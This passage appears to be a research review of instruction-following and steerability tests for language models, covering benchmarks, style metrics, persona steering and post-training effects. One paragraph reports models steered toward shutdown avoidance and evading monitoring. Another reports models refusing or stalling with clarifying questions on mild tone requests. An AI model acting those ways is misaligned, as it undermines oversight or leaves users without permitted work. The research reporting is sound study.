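| GPT-5 nano | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The best models lose only a few points as the number of constraints grows, while GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, loses 20. These scores are averages over constraints. A high prompt-level score is much harder to get, because a response must meet every constraint to count. If GPT-5.5 independently met each of 20 constraints with probability 0.91, it would produce a fully correct document only about 15% of the time.

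Extra constraints could lower scores because they make each section harder to write or because the model loses track of a longer list. To isolate the second effect, Goldstein and colleagues compared sections that had the same number of constraints, in documents with increasing numbers of constraints elsewhere. For each step up in level, a section's score fell by 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. The leading models therefore follow one section's constraints almost as well when other sections have many. In an earlier and cruder test of the same problem, Distyl AI asked 20 models to write a business report containing a long list of keywords, and found that they favoured the instructions that came first.

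The leading models do worse on constraints that apply to the whole document, even though these tasks have far fewer constraints. The gap remains when both kinds of task have ten constraints or fewer, so the number of constraints doesn't explain it. It is possibly because a model can break a whole-document rule anywhere in the text. However, GPT-5 nano does as well as GPT-5.5 on these tasks, which suggests that they measure something other than general ability. These tasks are also the closest to how most people write prompts, with a request followed by rules for the entire answer.

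In three pairs in the table, the newer model scores lower overall. GPT-5.6 Sol is below GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 is below Opus 4.8, and GLM-5.3 is below GLM-5.2. The GLM pair is the most informative because both versions have the same base model and differ only in post-training. They average the same with an outline, but GLM-5.3 scores 0.18 lower without one. Its post-training apparently made it worse at following rules throughout a document. All three drops are larger than the margins of error, but they come from one test with one style of prompt, so they can't establish a general trend.

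### Which constraints still fail

On LIFT, the leading models nearly always follow the outline, include the right number of emoji and cover the required content. They differ most on lists, tables, code and capital letters. Models still don't reliably write entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case when instructed to, although IFEval already included those instructions in 2023. Models with similar averages can have different weak points. Kimi K3 scores 0.98 on code snippets, while the three other leading models in that comparison score between 0.73 and 0.83.

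The high marks for content deserve some caution because the judge, Gemma, is lenient. People checked 305 of its verdicts and rejected 78 of the answers, 45 of which Gemma had accepted. Gemma rejected only 6 of the 227 answers that people accepted. Showing it only the relevant section helped, since it accepted 68 of the 78 bad answers when it saw the whole document.

Some types of constraint in IFBench are much harder than others. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues broke down the results by type for a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by current standards. Before any special training, the model met 45% of the constraints that involve counting, 13% of those on sentence form and 7% of those on word choice, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. Constraints like these are hard partly because a model writes from left to right and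 can't easily go back and change what it has written. Newer models can plan and check a draft before they answer, which probably explains some of the rise in scores since then.

### Do more capable models score higher?

Separate tests of instruction following would add little if these scores simply rose with general ability. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found that models that did well on SWE-bench (software repairs) also tended to do well on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), with a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models from ten developers. Amin had IFEval scores for only four models, which is too few to establish whether they follow the same pattern. Amin predicts that IFEval and GPQA scores will prove to be correlated once at least eight leading models have both.

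The IFBench results from May suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index but far down the IFBench ranking, within about four points of Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model from the same company. Models from the same developer tended to score similarly. According to Ai2, Artificial Analysis' explanation is that developers train heavily on coding and the use of software tools, which rarely improves instruction following.

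LIFT's results for the leading models are similar. Four of these models also appear in Artificial Analysis' announcement of June 2026, where Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the general index, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, GPT-5.5 scored 55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. LIFT ranks them in exactly the reverse order. Four models would fall in that order by chance one time in 24, so the result doesn't show that ability harms instruction following, but it gives no support to the idea that ability improves it.

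Ability does matter among less capable models. On LIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.63 and 0.65, well below Opus 4.8, and small models' performance fell most as the number of constraints grew. A model probably needs a certain level of ability to follow many rules at once, and beyond that level the developer's choices in post-training matter more.

### What a checker misses

Most of what people want from a text can't be counted. A word count can't show whether a tenant's letter to a landlord is firm without being rude. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints have no simple check and that some of theirs may seem contrived. For example, hardly anyone needs an answer in which the number of letters in every word is prime, and a model that can't write one may still be easy to steer towards a better letter.

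Language models could judge the instructions that a program can't check, but they aren't yet good enough to replace programs. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked 22 judge models to rank several answers to the same prompt by how well each answer followed the prompt's instructions. They measured agreement with the correct ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. Judges had more difficulty with constraints on style and situation, which a program can't check, than with objective ones.

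An average score can also hide the failures that matter most for steering. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents and separated rules that matched the models' default behavior from rules that opposed it. Every model followed the opposing rules less often than its overall score suggests. A user gains little from telling a model to do what it would have done anyway, so the score on opposing rules is a better measure of steerability.

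Finally, developers can train models against a published checker. When Goldstein and colleagues used constraints like IFBench's for RLVR, a small model's IFBench score rose by 16 points, but its scores on two broader tests fell slightly. IFBench's constraints and code have been public since July 2025, along with 29 further constraints for training. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise from below 50% to 83% came from training on them.

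## Tests of style, tone and persona

A program can't count politeness, so researchers who test style use indirect measures. Some use formulas that score one aspect of a text, and others have a language model judge the writing. The results depend a good deal on which measure they use.

### Goals as points in a space

Chang and colleagues describe every text by four numbers: reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and length. They measure reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the American school grade a text suits. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. Lexical diversity is the average number of words a text runs before the share of distinct words falls below 72%.

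To put the four on one scale, they measured 8,303 texts and set 0 and 1 at the ends of the middle 95% of the values. The range from 0 to 1 covers grades 2.8 to 12.9 for reading difficulty and 78 to 1,509 words for length.

A text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and so is a user's goal. Let $\mathbf z_0$ be the original text, $\mathbf z^*$ the goal and $\hat{\mathbf z}$ the model's rewrite. The distance between the rewrite and the goal has a part $a$ along the direction the user asked for and a part $b$ at right angles to it. The three measures are

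$$\text{steering error}=\lVert \mathbf z^*-\hat{\mathbf z}\rVert=\sqrt{a^2+b^2},$$

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{a}{\lVert \mathbf z^*-\mathbf z_0\rVert},\qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{b}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf z}-\mathbf z_0\rVert}.$$

Miscalibration measures how far the rewrite undershot or overshot, as a share of the change the user wanted. Orthogonality measures side effects by comparing movement at right angles to the requested change with the total movement.

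In an example with only two dimensions, reading difficulty and formality, a text starts at (0.3, 0.4). The user wants it harder to read but equally formal, so the goal is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7), which is 0.1 too low on difficulty and 0.3 too high on formality, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.3^2}$, or 0.32. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The text moved a total distance of 0.42, including 0.3 in formality, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71. Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the requested and actual directions, here 45 degrees.

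Each of the 2,048 requests in the main test names only three of the four attributes. The prompts use ordinary words, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Because "slightly" has no exact size, the scoring sorts goals and rewrites into the same bands before comparing them. The prompt also instructs the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounds awkward.

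### Bigger models, same side effects

Larger and newer models hardly did better than smaller and older ones. The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. An error of 0.45 entirely in reading difficulty would be about four and a half school grades.

Larger models matched the requested size of a change better. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter one. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had the fewest side effects in its family, still had a median orthogonality of 0.718, so a typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested way. A change in a random direction in four dimensions would typically score about 0.9.

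Many of the side effects follow correlations in ordinary writing. Difficult texts are usually formal, and when Llama-3.3-70B was asked for harder text with no mention of formality, its output tended to become more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions, as in a request for a formal letter in easy English. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Qwen models had the same weakness.

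Better prompts fixed only part of the problem. With the small Llama model, adding specific editing advice and dropping the ban on other changes cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every wording. Keeping the best of four attempts worked better, lowering the small model's steering error to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's on a single attempt. Each further doubling, up to 128 attempts, reduced the error by at most 0.031.

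Chang and colleagues then trained the small model, penalizing it for steering error. They used a simpler test with two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change only one at a time. The table shows averages.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
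| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's low orthogonality is misleading. Returning a text unchanged gives a miscalibration of 1, so the model's score of 0.986 means it hardly moved texts towards the goal. In 13% of cases it copied the original, which produces no side effects. After training, it stopped copying and got much closer to the goals, while the share of movement in unrequested directions stayed about the same.

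The reward had to penalize both side effects and miscalibration. Penalizing only side effects lowered orthogonality to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463, worse than doing nothing. Penalizing only miscalibration more than doubled side effects.

The paper also reports that training almost closed the gap in side effects between requests that follow the usual correlation and requests that oppose it. Disappointingly, this was mostly because side effects increased on the easier requests, which follow the correlation. Orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on those requests and barely changed on the opposing ones, from 0.330 to 0.317.

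Chang and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 to 2025. The numbers may not hold for models from late 2026.

### Do the formulas capture style?

One of the trained model's rewrites shows how the formulas can go wrong. The model was asked to make a news story much more informal. The story was about Natalia Kills, a singer who had been fired as a judge on a television talent show. The rewrite was chatty throughout, saying for example that she was "totally getting roasted on Twitter", and its formality dropped to the bottom of the scale. But its sentences averaged 33 words, up from 23 in the original, so the Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, which accounts for essentially all of the remaining steering error. Some readers would find the new version tiring, but I doubt many would find it nearly three school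 grades harder.

The formality score has a similar blind spot. Replacing "residence" with "pad" leaves it unchanged, because both words are nouns.

In other cases the numbers match what a reader would notice. In one, the model was asked to make a Reddit post that began "well this happened last night past midnight" more formal but easier to read. Before training, it wrote "The aforementioned incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight", which is formal but hard to read. After training, it used plainer words and cut the average sentence length from 22.5 words to 12.5.

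To check the formulas, Chang and colleagues had a small language model compare originals with rewrites. Its judgments matched the formulas on the direction of change 84% of the time for length, 73% for formality and for reading difficulty, and 67% for lexical diversity. These figures are hard to interpret because the model also makes mistakes. Its judgment of which text was more verbose differed from the word count about one time in six, even though word counts are reliable.

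The paper uses these formulas because anyone can inspect them, and leaves style in the fuller sense to later work. I think its main finding holds despite the objection, because models did change sentence lengths and word types that the prompt told them to leave alone. The formulas can't measure how much users would mind these changes.

### Steering towards a persona

Other tests measure whether a prompt can give a model a personality or a set of opinions. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues published an early one in 2024, in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. To make a model more conscientious, they put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" into its system prompt as principles, then showed it other statements and asked whether it would say them. They used opposite statements to push the model the other way.

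Their index compares the model's answers before and after steering. Let $p$ be the unsteered behaviour, $p_k^+$ the behaviour after $k$ statements in the positive direction, and $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ the two extremes, in which every answer is positive or every answer is negative. With $W$ as a distance between distributions, the index for the positive direction is

$$\gamma_k^+=\frac{W(p,\hat p^+)-W(p_k^+,\hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}.$$

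The index is roughly the change in the share of answers that fit the persona. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time without steering. If a prompt raises that to 95%, the index is about 0.15. If the opposite prompt lowers it to 50%, the index in that direction is about 0.30.

Miehling and colleagues found that many models of the time had limited steerability, because their unsteered behaviour already leaned one way and they often moved more easily in one direction than the other. The index doesn't fully separate these two causes. The model in the example can't score above about 0.2 for agreeableness, however closely it follows the prompt, because its unsteered behaviour is already near the limit. A yes-or-no answer about what a model would say is also weak evidence of how it writes.

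Earlier work found that models adopted personas with unusual combinations of traits less readily than those with common ones. This resembles the trouble models have writing English that is both formal and easy to read.

The benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets targets for personality, sentiment and language at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broadest target is to sound enthusiastic, the next is to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific is to include the word "hooray". Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it met the target and followed the rest of the request, and on how fluently it read.

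The abstract's warning that control often gets worse as targets become more specific applies to methods that alter a model's internal activations. Plain prompting scored about 3 at all three levels of specificity, and Gemma-2-9B averaged 3.10 with a prompt and 0.81 without. However, the three models tested have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024.

Prompts can also greatly change how models answer political questions. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), models picked the neutral option for 37.9% of questions by default and for 1.9% under one political framing. But more extreme framings did not reliably produce larger shifts.

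### Does capability make a model harder to steer?

Miehling and colleagues noticed that more sophisticated models tended to be more steerable. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested this relationship on two sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. The test concerned instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown or evading monitoring. A short line added to each of 76 scenarios either encouraged or forbade such steps. Another model judged whether the answers contained them, and the difference between the rates with the encouraging and forbidding lines measures how much the added line changed the model's behaviour.

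For the instruction-tuned version, the difference grew from 67.6 points at 4 billion parameters to 78.9 at 30 billion. It shrank from 71.8 to 69.0 for the version trained for long reasoning, and from 42.4 to 34.7 for the base model. The models gave only one answer per scenario, so chance could account for any of these changes. It is safer to conclude, as Hoscilowicz does, only that greater capability need not make a model less steerable.

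Most of the growth in the instruction-tuned version came from the line that encouraged bad behaviour. After that line, the smaller model behaved badly in 71.8% of answers and the larger one in 81.7%. This responsiveness helps malicious users as well as honest ones, which gives developers a reason to limit it.

### Tones that models resist

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compares more recent models, one from each of six developers. Every model followed ordinary format and style requests on at least 18 of 20 prompts, and used the same formats on at most five of 20 when not asked to. These items were only a check that the experiment worked, and 20 easy requests can't show much about the harder combinations that Chang and colleagues tested.

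The models differed when a request conflicted mildly with values that developers usually train into them. The 100 items of this kind are requests for the wrong tone or emphasis in an everyday situation, such as a message with an unkind premise, but not for anything explicitly harmful. When pressed for the unkind version, Claude Opus 4.7 refused and offered an alternative on 91% of items, GPT-5 on 89%, Qwen3.7-Max on 61%, DeepSeek-R1 on 41%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 23% and Llama-3.3-70B on 12%.

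Even without that pressure, Opus 4.7 answered 60% of these requests with a clarifying question, and Llama did so for 42%. The other four models did so for at most 5%. Asking a question may be sensible in a conversation, but it leaves a user who wanted a draft without one.

Another 100 items included an instruction to keep concerns about values out of the reasoning. Opus 4.7 complied but openly objected on 17 and refused on 8, while GPT-5 objected on 5 and refused on 16. The other four models resisted once in 400 answers. GPT-5 also declined to explain its reasoning on 99 of 100 items with instructions to do so, although it still gave an answer. No other model declined to explain. GPT-5's behavior here looks more like a deliberate rule than an inability to follow instructions.

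Jalal-Kamali used the six models as judges, hiding which model had written each answer and excluding each model's verdicts on its own answers. The judges mostly agreed, but they also saw a note on what each item was meant to test. When they rejudged a sample of answers, they repeated 96% of the original labels with the note and 87% without it. That difference is too small to explain a spread from 12% to 91%.

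So a model can be easy to steer in format but very hard to steer toward certain tones. This fits the high rates at which Claude models changed lawful business instructions in AlShikh's test, described earlier. The result here doesn't show a trend over time, since there was only one model from each developer.

### Banned punctuation

A ban on em dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing, is one of the simplest style instructions. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had models write thousand-word essays on ten everyday topics under three prompts. The first had no restrictions, the second banned formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold text, and the third also banned em dashes by name. The table shows the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

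| Model | No restrictions | Formatting banned | Em dashes banned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |

Even when explicitly told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used them more often than people did in eight published essays, which averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words. Its rate was higher still in 5,000-word essays, at about 7 per 1,000 words.

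The newer OpenAI model obeyed the ban on em dashes completely, but it had rarely used them before. Under the ban, either model suits users who dislike em dashes, but Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence of steerability because it went from frequent use to none.

Freeburg treats the sharp drop in dashes in the middle column as good compliance by Opus 4.6. In Chang and colleagues' terms, it is a side effect, because the prompt banned headings and lists but did not mention dashes. Many users would welcome the change, but an essayist who likes dashes would have to ask for them.

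### Word limits

A request for a certain length can mean a maximum, a minimum or a target, and it isn't always clear which one a test measures. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), models answered questions on 28 topics under several word limits. With a limit of 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881 on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash 612, GPT-4o 504 and Grok 4 280. All four averages are within the limit, so a pass-or-fail check would treat them alike, but someone who expected about 1,000 words would be satisfied with Sonnet's answer and annoyed by Grok's.

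Newer models differ just as much. *MA-Bench* (2026), a planning test, includes a cap on the length of written briefs. With the cap, GPT-6 Astra typically wrote about 2,300 words, Claude Opus 5 about 3,700 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 5,200. Gemini's shortest brief was longer than GPT-6 Astra's longest. Without the cap, GPT-6 Astra typically wrote about 7,100 words, so it was clearly responding to the instruction.

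Extreme length limits have been a problem for language models for some time. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that the models it tested handled moderate limits but mostly struggled with very short and very long ones.

Exact lengths are even harder to meet, and the wording of the request matters more than it should. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, phrasing the requirement in many ways. They gave each version to models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the latter with reasoning switched off. The table shows the average success rate of eleven models.

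| Instruction (for eight words) | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except eight. | 18.7% |

The last row comes from a second run, in which the plain wording scored 49.2%.

For word counts, short, direct wording with the number near the front looks like better advice than Anthropic's, which is to say what you want rather than what you don't want. The results above seem to support Anthropic's advice, but "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" did as well as the plain version, at 50.1%. Among nine of the models, a positive sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7%, almost as low as the "avoid" version's 33.8%. When the task was to return data in a strict format, the "avoid" wording did best, so there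 may be no general rule.

Wording also changed the ranking of the models. Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except eight". A benchmark that uses only one phrasing therefore partly measures how well each model handles that phrasing. Five human readers judged whether each of the six original wordings required an exact count. For every wording, at least 90% of their judgements were that it did, so ambiguity is not the main explanation for the effect of wording.

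The plain version had a success rate of 49.5%, but the answers missed the target length by only 0.71 words on average. An error that small matters for a form field with a fixed length but hardly at all for a letter. Widening the target to 8 to 12 words raised success to 89.4% among six of the models.

### Imitating a person's writing

People who want a model to write in their own voice usually can't describe it, so the natural approach is to give the model samples of their writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested this with the writing of more than 400 ordinary authors and over 40,000 outputs per model. It used several measures of style, including tools that guess who wrote a text, tools that decide whether two texts have the same author, and detectors of AI writing.

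The models imitated an author's style reasonably well in news and email but struggled with blogs and forum posts, probably because news and email follow conventions that a model can reproduce without learning much about the author. The style of a blog post is more personal, and the models could not pick it up from a few samples.

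## Comparing models before and after a stage of training

Two released models usually differ in many ways. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5 on LIFT, the test with up to 80 constraints, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the cause was new data, a different base model or a change in post-training. Testing one model before and after a stage of training rules out most of these explanations. Both versions have the same size and earlier training, so a difference in score too large to be chance comes either from the stage in between or from how the testers prompted each version.

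Looser comparisons can mislead, as *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found for "warm restraint", a quality of conversational replies. Models built for reasoning scored far below separately trained chat models, which suggested that reasoning lowered the score. But in 11 other models where users can switch reasoning on and off without changing anything else, switching it on made three significantly better and none significantly worse.

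Some researchers compare a company's published base model with its published assistant. This tests a real post-training recipe but doesn't separate the effects of its stages. Others run a single stage themselves, usually on small models and often only once, because training is expensive.

### Steering from examples

A user who wants emails in their own style can paste in some old ones and hope the model picks up the pattern. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tests how post-training affects this kind of steering, using Spectrum Suite, a new collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In one task, the model sees some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and has to predict their next one. Because people answer differently, the model can't rely on general knowledge alone.

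They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. For a fair comparison, they tried three prompt layouts on each instruction-tuned model and kept the best result. They also ran the experiment on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, again with examples in the prompt. The table shows how accuracy changed after instruction tuning.

| | Comparisons | Fell | No significant change | Rose |
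|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering from examples | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General capability | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(The published counts in each row add up to one less than the total.) Two of the seven rises were on predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants on.

Accuracy often fell only slightly after instruction tuning. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma went from 42.1% to 40.4% and Llama from 41.6% to 39.4%. The models' confidence changed far more. Sorensen and colleagues also measured loss, which is high when a model gives the person's real answer a low probability. Gemma's loss on the survey task rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% before instruction tuning and under 2% after it. For Gemma and Qwen, loss rose in all 50 comparisons. The instruction-tuned models guessed nearly as well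 as before, but they were very confident in their wrong answers, so asking again would rarely produce the right one.

Post-training made these models much easier to steer with a description of the task, but somewhat harder to steer with examples. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, the base models gave a valid answer less than 20% of the time with only a description, compared with over 70% for the instruction-tuned models.

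Sorensen and colleagues offer three hypotheses about the cause and leave testing them to later work. Instruction tuning may create strong expectations that examples can't override, developers may train models too heavily on tasks with a single right answer, or they may overfit models to particular benchmarks. The second hypothesis resembles the complaint that benchmarks have made models rigid.

A side experiment compared base models trained on a small set of ordinary capability tasks with base models trained on an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite. The models trained on capability tasks produced much less varied output, with 12.7 distinct valid answers per 100 attempts when given a description, against 21.8 for the Spectrum Suite models. But the two sets of models were almost equally steerable from examples. Single-answer data may therefore explain the loss of variety better than the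 loss of steerability, though the experiment used supervised training on a few thousand sequences, which is far from a commercial recipe.

### How Spectrum Tuning works

Spectrum Tuning is an alternative to ordinary instruction tuning. It trains the base model on the training portion of Spectrum Suite.

Suppose one task is to predict a person's film ratings. The training software writes out a description of the task, followed by the person's ratings in random order, each paired with its film. The model predicts each rating in turn, and the software adjusts the model to make the real rating more likely. It doesn't train the model to predict the description or the names of the films. In a fifth of cases, the software leaves out the description and also doesn't train the model on the first rating, since the model would have nothing to base that prediction on. The model goes through the data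 once.

The model has to predict the first rating from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible ratings. It does best on each later rating by adjusting to the ones this person has already given. Ordinary instruction tuning usually shows one answer per request, so it doesn't teach the model how answers vary.

On tasks from sources not used in training, the new models matched their base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, beat it in three and fell short in two. They had lower loss in 14 of the 15. Given only a description, they produced an average of 36.7 distinct valid answers per 100 attempts, compared with 11.7 for the instruction-tuned models and 5.8 for the base models.

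However, on open-ended chat prompts, the models trained with Spectrum Tuning often failed to follow requirements such as "In five words". They were also generally worse than the instruction-tuned models on standard capability tests. Spectrum Tuning is useful evidence that a model can learn to follow a description without losing the variety of its outputs, but the resulting models would do badly on the kind of instructions IFEval tests.

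### Training on mathematics, testing on instructions

Spectrum Suite compares finished models, so it can't show which stage of post-training caused the decline. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) isolated one stage, RLVR on mathematics, in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. They trained two small models on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding only a correct final answer. Before and after this training, they gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt in IFEval and IFBench, the two tests with constraints that a program can check. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

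| Model | Test | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

In all four pairs, the model followed instructions more often on an average attempt after training, but it failed all 32 attempts on more prompts. On IFEval, the share of prompts that Qwen3-8B-Base got right at least once fell by 9.8 points, or about 53 prompts.

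Both changes can happen together because many prompts that had mixed results before training no longer did afterwards. The model always succeeded on some of them and always failed on others. The models had become more like Model B in the earlier example with ten prompts.

Some of the lost successes may have had little value. A base model's output varies a lot, so a few of 32 rambling attempts might avoid commas by accident and pass IFEval's check. Wei and colleagues are more concerned about the effect on later training, which can reward a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it. They call the change "support reshaping", where support means the successes frequent enough to appear within a fixed number of attempts.

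Both models come from Alibaba's Qwen series, and each has 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained each model only once per condition, so another run with a different random seed could give different numbers, although four results in the same direction are unlikely to be pure luck.

The same polarisation appears in larger and newer models on other tasks. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on three tests of agents. On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a suitable product, the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B solved in some but not all of 128 attempts fell from 87.6% before post-training to 30.0% after it. The share it always solved rose from zero to 26.0%, and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%.

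Across models and tests, post-training reduced the benefit of extra attempts in 36 of 42 cases. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple extra prompt and a more forgiving way to call tools. The base models did much worse without this help on two of the three tests, but the post-trained models didn't receive it because it lowered their scores. The comparison therefore uses each model's better setting, and it covers completing tasks rather than following a user's constraints.

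McFadyen and colleagues found that each new generation from Anthropic and OpenAI solves a wider range of tasks. This is compatible with post-training narrowing a model's range, because a new generation may start from a better base model. Some of the narrowing looks avoidable. Oh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to solve Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes into place. Ordinary training gave a pass@1 of 46.5% and a pass@128 of 55.0%. When they made the model's attempts more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on easy ones, these scores rose to 61.1% and 69.7%, though the pass@128 was still below the untrained model's 76.6%.

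### The reverse experiment

Wei and colleagues also trained the same two models to follow instructions, and this did more harm. On problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the chance of at least one right answer fell for every number of attempts from 4 to 32. On a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share that a model failed on every attempt rose from 20.3% to 64.1%.

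The models retained their mathematical ability after training but began their responses differently. Before training, they typically started by working through the problem. Afterwards, most responses started with the answer, and the most likely first word was "Answer", which the base models would have chosen less than 2% of the time. When Wei and colleagues forced the trained models to begin with a step-by-step opening, their pass@32 recovered on both mathematics tests. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model with 9 billion parameters. After further instruction training, it no longer reasoned about mathematics problems unless forced to. Forcing it to reason restored its accuracy, except in a version trained on the same material nearly eight times.

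This means a model can stop using an ability by default without losing it. But the recovery came from controlling the first words of the output. Developers can no longer do this with Claude, so they would have to get the same effect with an instruction.

Doing both kinds of training in sequence didn't solve the problem. When mathematics training followed instruction training, the share of problems with both good and bad attempts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. The training method learns by comparing the two, so it had almost nothing left to learn from. In the opposite order, instruction training undid much of the earlier gain in mathematics. A penalty for moving too far from the mathematics-trained model protected its mathematics scores, but the penalty that protected them best also gave the smallest gains in instruction following.

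### Reasoning and obedience

In the experiments above, mathematics training raised average instruction following, but earlier work found the opposite. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced MathIF in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It is a set of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added constraints, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. They tested 23 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of problems. This shows that the models of early 2025 were bad at following such constraints, but not that learning to reason was the cause.

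Their training runs are better evidence. They trained four small Qwen2.5 models to reason by imitating long worked solutions from a stronger model, by RLVR, or by imitation followed by RLVR. They also tried RLVR with a small bonus for separating the reasoning from the answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that changed most.

| Training | All constraints met on MathIF | Average on mathematics tests |
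|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then RLVR | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| RLVR | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RLVR with format bonus | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The mathematics scores roughly doubled, while instruction following fell by up to half. Across the four models, 15 of the 16 training runs ended with a lower score on MathIF. But the evidence for a large effect comes mainly from one model. The other three started at 10% or less and lost at most three points. With 420 problems, a drop that small in any single run could be due to chance.

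Fu and colleagues think that long reasoning puts too much text between the user's instruction and the final answer. Two of their experiments support this. When they continued training a small reasoning model with its responses capped at about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), it met all the constraints on 19.1% of problems. With a cap of about 8,000, it met them all on 14.3%, although its mathematics was much better. When they repeated the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, just before the answer, the model met them all on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

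A user can repeat an instruction at the end of a prompt but usually can't insert it after the model has finished reasoning, so the last result is more useful to developers than to users.

Models also often ignore instructions about their reasoning. In *ReasonIF* (2025), Kwon, Zhu and colleagues gave six open reasoning models instructions such as to reason in a certain language, within a word limit or without commas. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in their reasoning, and 57.3% of the time when the same instructions applied to the visible response. When told to reason in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words." None of the six ever reasoned entirely in capitals or in the JSON data format when asked.

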